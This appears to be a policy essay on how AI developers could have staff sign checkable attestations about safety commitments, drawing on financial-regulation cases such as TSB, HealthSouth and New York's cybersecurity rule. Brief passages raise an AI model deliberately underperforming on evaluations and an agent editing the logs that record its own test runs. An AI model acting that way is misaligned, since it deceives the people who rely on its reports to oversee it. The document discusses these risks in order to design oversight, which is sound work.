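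The rules themselves can allow some exceptions. New York requires multi-factor authentication, in which a user proves her identity in a second way, such as by approving the login on her phone. The chief information security officer may approve an equally secure alternative in writing and must review it at least once a year. An AI developer could allow similar substitutions for a test that no longer works. But the officer who approves the alternative also signs the annual certification, and so vouches for her own judgement. The form should at least show when the signer also approved the exception.

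### How false certifications came to light

New York's regulator has found several certifications to be false or, in the words of some settlements, "improper". The known cases concern years before the 2023 amendment, so the firms involved could not have filed an acknowledgment instead.

The most instructive case is that of Residential Mortgage Services, a lender based in Maine. Regulation Tomorrow reports that in March 2019 an employee who handled mortgage applicants' personal data answered a fraudulent email. The company had multi-factor authentication, but she approved the intruder's login requests on her phone. After the fifth request she told the IT department, which found that someone had entered her account four times and blocked further access. The company didn't then find out whether the mailbox contained customers' private data or which customers it had to notify.

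A year later, the Department began a routine examination of the company, during which the company certified its compliance for 2019. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* recounts that the Department learned of the attack only through this examination. The company investigated properly only after the Department prompted it, 18 months after the breach. The Department concluded that the failure to investigate undermined the accuracy of the certificate, and the company paid $1.5 million.

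An officer could truthfully have signed a narrow statement that the company had installed multi-factor authentication, but would have found it much harder to sign one that had to list every intrusion in 2019 and the outcome of each investigation.

Breaches are prominent in the other cases. National Securities, a licensed insurer, suffered four, according to Patterson Belknap's *New York DFS Announces Settlement With Insurance Company Under Cybersecurity Regulation*. It had reported two of them to other regulators but not to the Department, and paid $3 million in a settlement that also covered a false certification for 2018, as Alston & Bird reports. Another insurer paid $1.8 million after an investigation found it had certified compliance for 2018 without the required authentication or an equivalent, according to Orrick's *NYDFS, insurance company reach $1.8 million cyber breach settlement*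 (2021). Orrick (2022) describes a company that paid $4.5 million after a phishing attack. The Department said the company's certifications for four consecutive years were improper, partly because the company had never adequately assessed its risks.

Healthplex, which manages dental insurance, also certified compliance for each year from 2018 to 2021. In 2021 an employee gave an attacker the login details for an email account with more than 100,000 emails spanning 20 years, according to Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*. The company lacked the required authentication and an adequate policy for deleting old data. Healthplex took more than four months to notify the Department, which allows 72 hours, according to the National Law Review.

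These settlements don't establish that the signers lied. The Department made that kind of allegation against the title insurer First American, in charges still pending in 2021. Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* lists three counts of falsely certifying while aware of material deficiencies, one for each year from 2017 to 2019.

In these accounts, an examination or a breach exposed the problem, and the certificate then counted as a further violation. At an AI developer, a false statement about a safety test could go undetected for much longer. The law requires a company to tell the victims when a mailbox is stolen, but if an engineer skips a safety test, there may be no victim and no visible event for years.

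### Do people behave more honestly after signing?

An AI developer might hope that a solemn text would make its signers more truthful, as well as more accountable. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It reports an online experiment in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game where they could gain money by evading tax. Some participants took no oath. The others first took one of 21 honesty oaths, which a group of 44 researchers had proposed and selected.

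Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased the tax that people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most successful nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no statistically significant benefit. Neither the experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best, though the experts came closer.

So wording can matter, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to guess the best version. The invented developer, which has 25 signers, couldn't find it by experiment either. If four in five signers would be honest anyway, a standard calculation suggests it would need roughly 300 signers per version to reliably detect even the largest of these effects.

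The oaths were also promises about future conduct, so they resemble an undertaking more than an attestation. When an engineer signs a statement in May about a test in April, she can no longer change whether she ran it, only whether she reports it truthfully.

*Management summary Research Study*, from the Prague University of Economics and Business, suggests that well-designed oaths could reduce dishonesty inside organisations. They may, but a short game can't establish that. The players made their choices within minutes of taking the oath, whereas an employee might sign a similar form every month for ten years, and the words could lose their effect. The players also had no manager waiting for a signature, no colleagues whose work a refusal would delay, and no job or promotion to lose. An oath also won't stop an employee from signing something false because she has misunderstood the test or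 trusted the wrong person. A sentence promising honesty is easy to include, but the developer should put most of its effort into making the rest of the statement definite.

### Making one commitment checkable

Suppose commitment 17 in the invented developer's framework is "Before release, we apply appropriate safeguards so that the risk of biological misuse is sufficiently minimised." A hurried lawyer might turn this into "I confirm that we sufficiently minimised the risk of biological misuse." Nobody could use a log to disprove that sentence, because "sufficiently" is undefined.

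To improve it, the company first has to establish what its staff actually do to keep the commitment. In this example, they have a set of 600 dangerous requests and a filter that is supposed to stop the model from answering them. On 2 March, before any testing, the head of biological safety wrote a scoring guide and set a limit of 12 useful answers out of 600. The engineer who ran the test could then sign this:

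> On 11 and 12 May I sent all 600 requests in set B4 to model build 7.2, with filter version 31 switched on. Using the scoring guide of 2 March, I counted 9 useful answers, below the guide's limit of 12. This was the second run on build 7.2. The first, on 9 May with filter version 30, produced 14 useful answers, and we changed the filter afterwards. On 13 May I read the complete logs of both runs and asked the two other testers whether there had been any other runs. They said no, and to my knowledge there were none. There is one exception to report, which is that we did not run the tests in languages other than English that section 6 of the framework, version of 10 January, also requires.

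The second paragraph matters as much as the first. If it were left out, every sentence about the May test could still be true, but the reader wouldn't know that the safeguards had failed three days earlier. The person deciding on the release needs to know this to ask whether the engineers improved the filter generally or only made it block these 600 requests.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it to be false |
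|---|---|
| She sent 600 requests to build 7.2 on 11 and 12 May | Server logs with fewer requests, other dates or a different build |
| She counted 9 useful answers under the guide | Her own scoring sheet with a higher number |
| The limit was 12 on 2 March | An edit history in which someone raised it after the first run |
| She read both logs on 13 May | Access records showing that she never opened them |
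| She knew of no other run | A log of a third run and a message telling her about it |
| The missing language tests were the only exception | Another requirement of commitment 17 that she knew the team had skipped |

The engineer shouldn't sign that "fewer than 2 percent of dangerous requests get through", because she observed only a count and would be inferring the general rate from it. Nine out of 600 is 1.5 percent, but even if the requests were a random sample of what attackers would try, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.8 percent.

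Her statement also doesn't settle whether a limit of 12 was strict enough. The head of biological safety chose that limit and should sign a separate opinion, with reasons, that a model within it is safe enough to release. If he can't give reasons, then nobody knows what "sufficiently minimised" means, and the company should find that out before the launch.

An earlier draft might have described build 7.2 as "the version that customers will get". The engineer couldn't know that on 13 May, because her colleagues were still adjusting the model. She can vouch only for the build she tested. On launch day, the release manager can sign a statement that the company is releasing the same build with the same filter. If the company releases build 7.3, the engineer's statement remains true but no longer covers the product, and the release manager has to ask for a new test or list the missing test as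 an exception.

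## Deciding who signs

The engineer who tested the biological safeguards can sign for commitment 17 because she ran the test. The hypothetical developer must still decide which of its 25 possible signers will sign for the other 39 commitments. It could have one senior officer sign for everything, have each commitment's owner (the person who runs the work behind it) sign for that commitment alone, or have all 25 sign the same statement. The choice is difficult because the people who know most about a test usually have the least power to decide on the release.

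### One officer, each owner or everyone

A single senior signer, as in SB 1047, gives a regulator one person to question. She can also delay the release or move staff onto an unfinished test. But she can know only what people told her and how she checked it. She bears the risk if the statement is false, and her natural defence is that her staff misled her. The staff signed nothing, and each can reply that nobody asked about the problem.

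An owner knows far more than the chief executive about a much smaller area. An engineer who owns a test, for example, knows how many times she ran it and what happened on the run that went badly. Her statement about the test is more reliable than the chief executive's would be, but she bears a risk out of proportion to her influence, and her manager may press her to sign.

The owners' statements can also all be true even though the release breaks the framework. Suppose the engineer tests the model with its filter on, and the deployment team gives one large customer a version without the filter. Both sign truthfully, but nobody has vouched for the unfiltered version. If that customer causes harm, each owner can correctly say her own part was sound.

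If all 25 people sign a statement covering all 40 commitments, most of them vouch for work they never saw, and each may assume that someone else has checked it. Game theorists call a simple model of this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of n signers would lose b if a false statement got through, and could prevent this by checking at a cost of c, which is less than b. None can see whether the others have checked. If they all behave alike, each checks with the probability p at which checking costs exactly as much as it can be expected to save:

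c = b(1 − p)^(n − 1)

The chance that nobody checks is then (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)). If checking costs a fifth of the possible loss, a lone signer always checks. With two signers, each checks 80 percent of the time, and the chance that neither does is 4 percent. With 25, each checks about 6 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 19 percent.

These numbers are only illustrative, because real colleagues can talk to each other and some would check out of duty. Still, the company can avoid the problem by assigning each check to one named person. It can then ask all 25 people to sign only a narrower statement that each can honestly make: "I know of no departure from the framework that is missing from the attached list." Anyone who knows of an unlisted departure must then speak up or sign something false.

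### How sub-certifications pass upwards

American companies often combine owners' statements with a senior officer's through sub-certification. The usual sequence is:

1. The company lists the processes behind its financial report and names someone responsible for each.
2. Those people check their own areas, sign a statement and list any problems.
3. Their managers combine the answers, decide which problems are important and sign for the department.
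4. The chief executive and chief financial officer review the results, ask questions and sign the certification that the law requires.

Software can send the requests for statements automatically. HighBond's *Automating a SOX 302 certification program* explains how to collect them from the owners of processes and controls before the officers sign. Choosing the signers is harder. The consultancy Deloitte says that identifying signers below the top executives is a common challenge, and recommends statements about individual processes and controls.

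Many companies have lower-level managers sign the same wording as the executives, a practice the lawyer Chris Hall criticised in Compliance Week. A warehouse manager has no way of knowing whether the accounts "fairly present" the company's finances, so it would be more useful for him to sign that he counted the stock on 31 March and found 40 items missing. The magazine also quoted Urton Anderson, an accounting professor, who had seen sophisticated schemes that did give managers responsibility for what they controlled.

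Another reason for executives to collect these statements is to protect themselves. Carter Ledyard & Milburn observed that sub-certifications had become more detailed and complex every year, and asked what good they were. FindLaw warned that they don't replace the senior signer's own diligence. Executives still need to read the statements to learn anything from them.

Qualifications tend to disappear when managers combine the answers. The engineer's statement on commitment 17 ended with an exception, and it might pass up the invented developer like this:

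- **Engineer:** "We did not run the tests in languages other than English that section 6 requires."
- **Team leader:** "Biological safeguard tests are complete, with some language coverage outstanding."
- **Head of evaluations:** "All tests required before release are substantially complete."
- **Chief executive:** "We followed our safety framework."

The last sentence is false, though everyone in the chain may have acted in good faith. The team leader shortened a long form, and the head of evaluations thought the gap was minor. If an exception has an 80 percent chance of being passed on at each of the three handovers, it has about a 51 percent chance of reaching the chief executive's statement. The remedy is to forbid managers from rewriting exceptions. They can add an opinion about how serious an exception is, but they have to pass on the original sentence with it.

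### Named duties in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime sets requirements according to people's jobs, rather than starting with a statement for them to sign. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most other authorised financial firms. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) describes its three parts. A regulator must approve people before they take the most senior roles. Firms must confirm every year that other staff who could cause significant harm are "fit and proper". Basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone.

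Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who is responsible for what. The map makes it harder for two managers to each claim that a task belonged to the other. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules, and regulators can sanction them personally if they don't. They have this duty whether or not they sign an attestation.

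The annual certificate differs from the attestations an AI developer would want. The firm vouches for the employee's character and competence, without any statement from the employee. A certificate that a trader is fit and proper doesn't show whether she followed a particular rule on a given day.

About 139,000 people hold such certificates, for about 261,000 functions, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a government consultation. Large firms reported making thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to the firms' own records. Firms had an interest in saying so because they bear the cost. A small minority of respondents argued that the certificates strengthened accountability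 below the top managers.

The government sided with the majority. In October 2026 the regulators proposed abolishing the certificates but keeping the senior managers' duties. They intend to make final rules in the second half of 2027 if Parliament changes the law.

An AI developer could copy the map of responsibilities in an afternoon by listing its 40 commitments and naming an owner for each. It couldn't copy the approval of senior staff, because it has no regulator to give it. It has little reason to copy the annual certificates, which are expensive for British firms and don't record whether anyone kept a specific promise.

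### The TSB migration

A bank can map responsibilities clearly and still receive a poor attestation. TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, was still using the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for it in 2015. That December, TSB decided to move to a new platform, which Sabadell's computing subsidiaries, SABIS, would build and operate.

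Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was accountable for the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. He later vouched for SABIS, whose Spanish company he had run as chief executive before joining TSB. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) on his conduct describes in unusual detail how assurances reached TSB's board.

SABIS was to rely on 85 other companies to supply TSB, and regarded four of them as critical. In October 2017 a report to the board raised the concern that TSB couldn't understand the risks in this supply chain. Services already moved to the new platform, including mobile banking and cash machines, had suffered faults, and recovery was sometimes too slow. But TSB didn't formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest.

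In April 2018 the assurances went up in four stages:

1. On 4 April SABIS asked its four critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. Three replied by the next day, and the fourth on 10 April. All but one of the replies included caveats about unfinished tests or tasks.
2. On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that the first three suppliers were confident and prepared. It mentioned a "few exceptions" where tests remained, but expected no cause for concern. It did not send him the suppliers' replies.
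3. On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board. One paragraph covered SABIS, which he wrote "is prepared" for the migration. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach SABIS's letter or mention the caveats.
4. On 18 April the board received a 972-page memorandum recommending the migration. It contained Abarca's attestation but not the letter.

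Other executives signed attestations for their own departments. All of them were identical apart from Abarca's extra paragraph, so the board could learn little from comparing them.

SABIS's letter and its suppliers' replies were partly forecasts, and Abarca's attestation repeated the forecast. SABIS completed the remaining tests it had mentioned on 17 April, but Abarca didn't ask for an updated letter. He also hadn't checked that SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it.

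TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, after which returning to the old platform was practically impossible. Online, mobile, telephone and branch services failed almost immediately. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve. In an independent review, the law firm Slaughter and May blamed both TSB and SABIS, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

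The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620, after a settlement discount, for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. His failings included relying too heavily on SABIS's letter. The regulator did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

A better attestation might not have prevented the failure. According to Tech Monitor, Slaughter and May found that TSB had run its performance tests on only one of two data centres, and so could not have detected the configuration faults that caused much of the trouble. A supplier could have described its own part accurately without knowing about those faults. QA Financial also reports that the board had heard of only about 800 of the more than 2,000 defects present when the platform went live. Still, if Abarca had attached the letter and the suppliers' replies, the directors would have seen the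 list of unfinished work and could have asked whether it was complete.

AI developers also depend on outside suppliers, such as cloud companies that hold model weights and firms that test models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has the company rely on outside evaluators' own assurances that they have enough staff. That may be reasonable, but anyone who signs an attestation based on such an assurance should attach the assurance, state its date and list any work the supplier had not finished.

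The British reforms would also abolish the regulatory category that Abarca's job came under. Firms would have to move the responsibilities in that category to other senior managers, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification* (2026). This would leave fewer people to approve, but some of the remaining managers might have to answer for technical work they understand less well than a chief information officer does.

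### A signer who can withhold release

In the European Union, a drug company can't release a batch of medicine for sale until a Qualified Person has certified it. Directive 2001/83/EC requires every manufacturer to have at least one such person permanently available. She normally needs a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject and at least two years' experience of testing medicines. For each batch, she certifies in a register that the company made and checked it as required by law and by the medicine's marketing authorisation, the licence that sets out how the medicine must be made and what specifications it must meet.

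The Qualified Person who certifies a batch of medicine seldom does the tests herself. EU manufacturing guidance allows her to rely on colleagues and on Qualified Persons at other sites, but she must have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. If something unexpected happens during manufacture, the guidance still allows her to certify the batch, provided it meets its registered specifications and an assessment finds that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

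Abarca and a Qualified Person both sign for other people's work. The law requires the Qualified Person's certificate before a batch can be released, so a manager who wants to ship the batch has a reason to give her the test results on time. TSB's board, by contrast, chose to treat Abarca's attestation as one input to its decision.

An AI developer could adopt the same rule for itself, but its signer would have a harder job. Safety frameworks are full of words like "appropriate", whereas a medicine has numerical specifications. Engineers may also adjust a model until the day of release, while a finished batch of medicine can be stored unchanged. Refusing to sign would cost the company much more, because it might hold up its most important product of the year rather than one batch of many. The signer would need more protection than a Qualified Person, but would probably have less because no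 statute supports her.

### Evaluation, security, training and deployment

METR's template separates the managers whose work creates the risk, such as the heads of research and product, from a chief risk officer who monitors them. An internal auditor gives the board assurance about both. The same separation would suit signatures. The head of product can sign for what her teams did, but her signature shouldn't be the one that permits the release, because she usually wants it to go ahead.

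Below that level, the work divides into areas where staff can vouch for quite different things.

| Area | What an owner can vouch for | What she can't know first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Which tests she ran, on which build, how many times and with what scores | Whether the model could have done better with other prompts, or deliberately underperformed |
| Security | Who had access to the weights, which protections were on and what her team found when it searched for intrusions | That nobody has stolen the weights |
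| Training | Which data the team used, what it filtered out and whether training continued after the tests | How the finished model will behave |
| Deployment | Which build and filters customers receive, and which customers have different settings | Whether the safeguards are strong enough |

Security statements need particular care, because if a head of security signs that "the weights are secure", a skilled thief could make that false without her noticing. She can instead sign that her team reviewed all access records from 1 January to 30 April, found three unexplained downloads, and has since explained two of them.

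Staff who train models are easy to overlook because few of a framework's commitments may mention them. But they know whether anyone trained the model further after the evaluation team had finished, and whether the test questions were in the training data. Either fact could make an honest statement about the evaluations misleading.

### What can a person vouch for when AI agents did the work?

An engineer who signs "I ran the tests" may increasingly mean that she told an AI agent to run them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Both figures are self-reported,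 and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26 percent. Neither figure measures how closely staff checked the work, which a signer would need to know.

The engineer should treat an agent's report that it finished a test as a claim by the party that did the work, which is how Abarca should have treated SABIS's letter. The report is not a sub-certification, because an employee who signs falsely can lose her job or face questions from an investigator, and an agent has no comparable stake in whether its report is true.

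*AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) describes how British financial regulators decided who answers for AI. They considered creating a separate responsibility for it, but the feedback was against this. They confirmed instead that the senior manager in charge of a business area also answers for the AI used there. By the same rule, a developer's head of evaluations would answer for the agents that run its tests. The rule makes it clear whom to ask, but it doesn't help her know what the agents did.

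Suppose an agent runs the test for commitment 17. It sends the 600 dangerous requests, scores the answers, and reports 9 useful ones and 591 harmless ones. The engineer rescores a random 60 of the 591 and agrees with the agent every time. Her check could easily miss errors that would change the result. If the agent had wrongly marked 4 useful answers as harmless, the true number of useful answers would be 13, above the limit of 12, but her sample would have a 65 percent chance of containing none of the four. She would have to rescore 311 answers to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, so she might as well rescore all 591.

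She could then sign this:

> On 12 May an agent running on build 6.4 sent all 600 requests to build 7.2 and scored the answers. I wrote its instructions but did not watch the run. The server log, which the agent cannot edit, shows 600 requests. The agent counted 9 useful answers, and I found the same 9 when I rescored all 600.

She names the agent's build because a model that scores its own answers, or those of a closely related model, may miss errors because of the same blind spots that caused them. If an agent could have edited the log, the log would be little more reliable than the agent's own report.

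When an evaluation produces too much text for anyone to read, as many do, the engineer could check the agent's reliability herself by planting 50 answers she knows to be useful and reporting how many it recognised. Her statement should still become narrower as the agent does more. If the agent also chose the requests, wrote the scoring guide and repaired the test when it failed, an engineer who read only its final summary can vouch for little more than having read it. The company should then pay for more checking or list the commitment as an exception.

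### A chain for the invented developer

The invented developer assigns its 40 commitments to 14 owners, none of whom has more than four. Four area heads are above them, for evaluation, security, training and deployment, and the release manager is the head of deployment. A chief safety officer, who doesn't report to the head of product, reviews the whole set, and the chief executive decides on the release. The other five people are three deputies and two lawyers.

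| Days before launch | Signer | What they sign |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 owners | A statement for each of the 40 commitments, with exceptions and any supplier's assurance attached |
| 5 | 4 area heads | "I read every statement in my area, checked at least one from each owner against the logs, and changed no exception." |
| 3 | Chief safety officer | A list of all 40 commitments and every exception, a description of her checks for gaps between areas, and whether she agrees to the release |
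| 2 | Chief executive | "I read all 40 statements and the full list of exceptions", followed by her decision and reasons |
| Launch day | Release manager | "The build and filters that customers receive are the ones named in the statements, except as listed." |

All 25 people see the chief safety officer's list before she signs it, and each signs a statement that they know of no departure missing from it. The engineer can then check that her exception about languages is still on it. A lawyer who negotiated an unfiltered version for a large customer would have to mention it, even though he isn't responsible for any of the commitments.

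The chief executive does not need a summary. Forty statements as long as the engineer's original one for commitment 17 would total about 5,000 words, compared with the 972 pages that TSB's board received, and would take less than half an hour to read.

The company's release system accepts a build only after the chief safety officer approves it, so her role is roughly that of a Qualified Person.

A deputy who knows the owner's work may sign if the owner is ill, but not if the owner has declined to sign. In that case, the commitment stays on the chief safety officer's list unsigned, with the owner's reason beside it.

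## Attaching personal consequences

The hypothetical developer now has statements and a chain of people to sign them, but no penalty yet for signing falsely. Under a signer's contract, the company can dismiss her or cancel shares she hasn't fully earned. It can't fine her, ban her from the industry or send her to prison, because those penalties require a law. The United States has threatened company executives with such penalties since 2002, and Britain has threatened senior bankers with them since 2016. Both have punished very few people for a careless or false assurance.

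### What the signer knew

Suppose the engineer's statement on commitment 17 is false because a colleague ran the test a third time and got a worse result. How much she should lose depends on why she left it out:

- She was negligent if she never asked the other testers and a careful engineer would have.
- She was reckless if a colleague hinted at another run and she signed without looking into it.
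- She acted knowingly if she had read the log of the third run.
- She acted wilfully, as American criminal courts usually understand the word, if she also knew that signing was unlawful.

Negligence is the easiest state of mind to prove, because an investigator only has to compare the inquiries the signer made with those she should have made. To prove knowledge, the investigator needs a message, an access record or a witness. Heavier penalties generally require knowledge, which is harder to prove.

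| Consequence | Usual mental element | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | None in most American states; in Britain, the employer needs a reasonable belief in misconduct | Usually nobody in America; in Britain, the employer must justify its decision |
| Loss of pay or equity | Whatever the contract or statute specifies, sometimes no fault at all | Whoever claims the money, as more likely than not |
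| Bar from the profession | Often dishonesty or recklessness, though serious incompetence can be enough | The regulator, as more likely than not |
| Civil fine | Negligence under some rules, knowledge under others | The regulator, as more likely than not |
| Prison | Usually knowledge or wilfulness | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt |

Loss of pay is the easiest personal consequence to impose without proving what someone knew. Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a chief executive must repay a year's bonuses if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, and a federal appeals court held in 2016 that this applies even if the misconduct was someone else's. An AI developer could likewise cancel the chief executive's bonus for a release if a signed statement supporting the release turned out to be materially false. This would give her a reason to check the statements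 before the release, but also to keep quiet about an error she discovered afterwards.

Banning people from the profession would be much harder to copy. AI evaluators need no licence, so an evaluator fired for lying could start at a competitor the following month. British banks and insurers must ask for references covering a candidate's previous six years. The Prudential Regulation Authority found in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) that firms were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contained an adverse comment. AI developers could exchange similar references, but an engineer who refused to sign something false might then struggle to get hired because of a note that she "delayed a release".

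Negligence requires a standard of care, which AI testing mostly lacks. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American courts ask what was reasonable and do not simply accept what was customary. In their example, from 1932, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver aboard, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Their analysis concerns companies, but if courts treated individual signers similarly, an engineer who hadn't read the logs couldn't defend herself just by saying that nobody at other developers reads them either.

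### Section 906 and the HealthSouth trial

Besides the section 302 certification, American chief executives and chief financial officers sign a shorter one under section 906, which is in the federal criminal code at 18 U.S.C. § 1350. It states that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. Unlike the section 302 certification, it is not limited to what the signer knows.

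As in New York's cybersecurity rule, the penalty provisions, rather than the wording of the statement, protect honest officers. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if she does so wilfully. A law on AI attestations could use the same drafting.

Officers who lied to investors could already be guilty of securities fraud, which carries a maximum of 25 years in prison under the same title. Section 906 therefore gave prosecutors a simpler charge, though not a harsher one. They would have to prove only that the officer signed and knew the report was wrong, without proving a whole scheme to defraud.

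Prosecutors failed to prove that in the best-known case. Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, and was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and five former chief financial officers testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on every count, as CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reports. Many lawyers had considered the case an ideal test of the new penalties, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*.

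One of those finance chiefs, Weston Smith, had been convicted on the certification charge, but through a guilty plea rather than a trial. In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof was lower than in the criminal case, held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Prosecutors seem to have used section 906 only sparingly since Scrushy's acquittal.

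A chief executive of an AI developer could use Scrushy's defence too, by saying that the head of evaluations never told her about the failed test. The hypothetical developer's rule that managers must pass on exceptions word for word would make this defence much weaker. If the list she signed includes the engineer's exception, a prosecutor wouldn't need to rely on witnesses who are trying to reduce their own sentences.

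It is less clear whether certification improved companies' reports. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that after the Act passed, American companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates but did more to change the business itself to hit a target, for instance by cutting research spending. These changes can't be attributed to certification alone, because the Act also introduced new supervision of auditors and the Enron scandal had frightened companies. A similar shift could happen at AI developers, where staff who face penalties for misreporting a score may choose an easier test and report its result accurately.

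In the summer of 2002, the SEC first ordered the heads of the largest companies to swear that their accounts were accurate, and investors' reactions were mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found in 2007 that share prices hardly responded to whether a company's officers had certified. Hirtle found in 2006 that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their officers did. Outsiders find a bank's loans hard to value, so they may learn more from a bank officer's certification than from one at another kind of company. If that explains the difference, certification could also be informative at AI developers, where outsiders can see even less.

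### Reasonable steps in British finance

Britain's duty to take reasonable steps makes senior managers in regulated finance answerable for carelessness. They must do what someone in their position could reasonably be expected to do to prevent their firm from breaking a rule in their area. The law firm Doyle Clayton explains in *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* that separate conduct rules also require them to delegate only to suitable people and to oversee what those people do.

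The parliamentary commission that proposed the regime in 2013 complained that bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament initially agreed to reverse the burden of proof, so that a senior manager would be guilty of misconduct unless she could show she had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this before the regime began in 2016, and the regulator now has to prove that she didn't take them.

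Reversing the burden of proof would catch more of the people who deliberately avoid learning about problems, but it would also catch careful people who kept poor records. At an AI developer, a statement that lists the signer's inquiries has some of the same effect and is fairer. The investigator still has to prove the case, but has the signer's own written account of what she did and didn't check.

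Regulators have rarely used these powers. By May 2026 they had brought no cases under the statutory duty of responsibility, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, and had relied on the conduct rules instead. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that they punished one senior manager in the regime's first seven years. They fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to identify a whistleblower. The fine on TSB's chief information officer followed in 2023. The PRA later fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808 for failings over four years, and he accepted terms that in effect exclude him from any regulated role, according to Macfarlanes' *Second fine by PRA for breach of Senior Manager Conduct Rules*. The law firm A&O Shearman counted this as only the third successful action against a senior manager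 under the conduct rules.

Staley's second case is the closest to a false attestation. He approved, but didn't write, a letter from Barclays to the FCA that contained misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* recounts that in 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, found he had been reckless and upheld a substantial fine. Staley could hardly blame a subordinate for misinforming him about his own life, but an AI executive who approves a letter about safety tests usually could blame a subordinate for errors in it.

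Regulators also have powers that the conduct-rule count leaves out. In 2026 the FCA banned Howard Duckett, a senior manager at a debt management firm, for failing to disclose that a court had disqualified him from being a company director, according to Solicitor News' *FCA bans senior manager for lack of honesty and integrity*. It also fined Richard Howson, the former chief executive of the collapsed construction company Carillion, £237,000 for being "knowingly concerned" in the company's misleading statements, as Mishcon de Reya's *Enforcement Watch issue 49* reports. The "knowingly concerned" rule requires knowledge, unlike the duty to take reasonable steps.

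Most investigations of senior managers end without a penalty. The FCA opened 12 in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in 2024 by the time it answered a freedom of information request. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024), it closed 32 over roughly the same period and took action in only two cases. The FCA then began opening investigations more often. Ashurst counts seven new ones between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives.

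These numbers could mean that the threat works so well that regulators seldom need to carry it out, or that regulators find the cases too hard to prove. In 2020 the FCA warned against reading too much into its early total of 34 investigations, because about 48,000 of the firms covered had come under the regime only in December 2019.

### Did British bankers behave better?

In the PRA's survey, 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms said that the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA acknowledged that these results called for caution, because respondents were giving their regulator their opinion of its own rules. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the roughly 120 firms surveyed were under a tenth of the institutions concerned. Everyone Reid interviewed for the article asked to remain anonymous because the subject was sensitive.

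The Banking Standards Board separately surveyed bank employees, who had less reason to flatter the regulator. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. This is modest evidence of improvement, but there was no comparable group of banks outside the regime, and memories of the financial crisis were also fading.

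Firms' own disciplinary records are less encouraging. Firms must notify the regulators when they formally warn, suspend or dismiss someone, or cut her pay, for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, although the regime covered some 7,850 senior positions. Firms did cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but rules on bonuses predate the regime, and the PRA couldn't tell whether the regime had any additional effect.

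The UK government and the regulators want to halve the burden on firms, so the current reforms go further than abolishing the annual certificates. Under the October 2026 proposals, firms could appoint people to some senior roles by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The PRA expects this to cut applications for approval by around 43 percent, and the regulators estimate the whole package would save about £2 billion over ten years, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

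### Prison for technology executives

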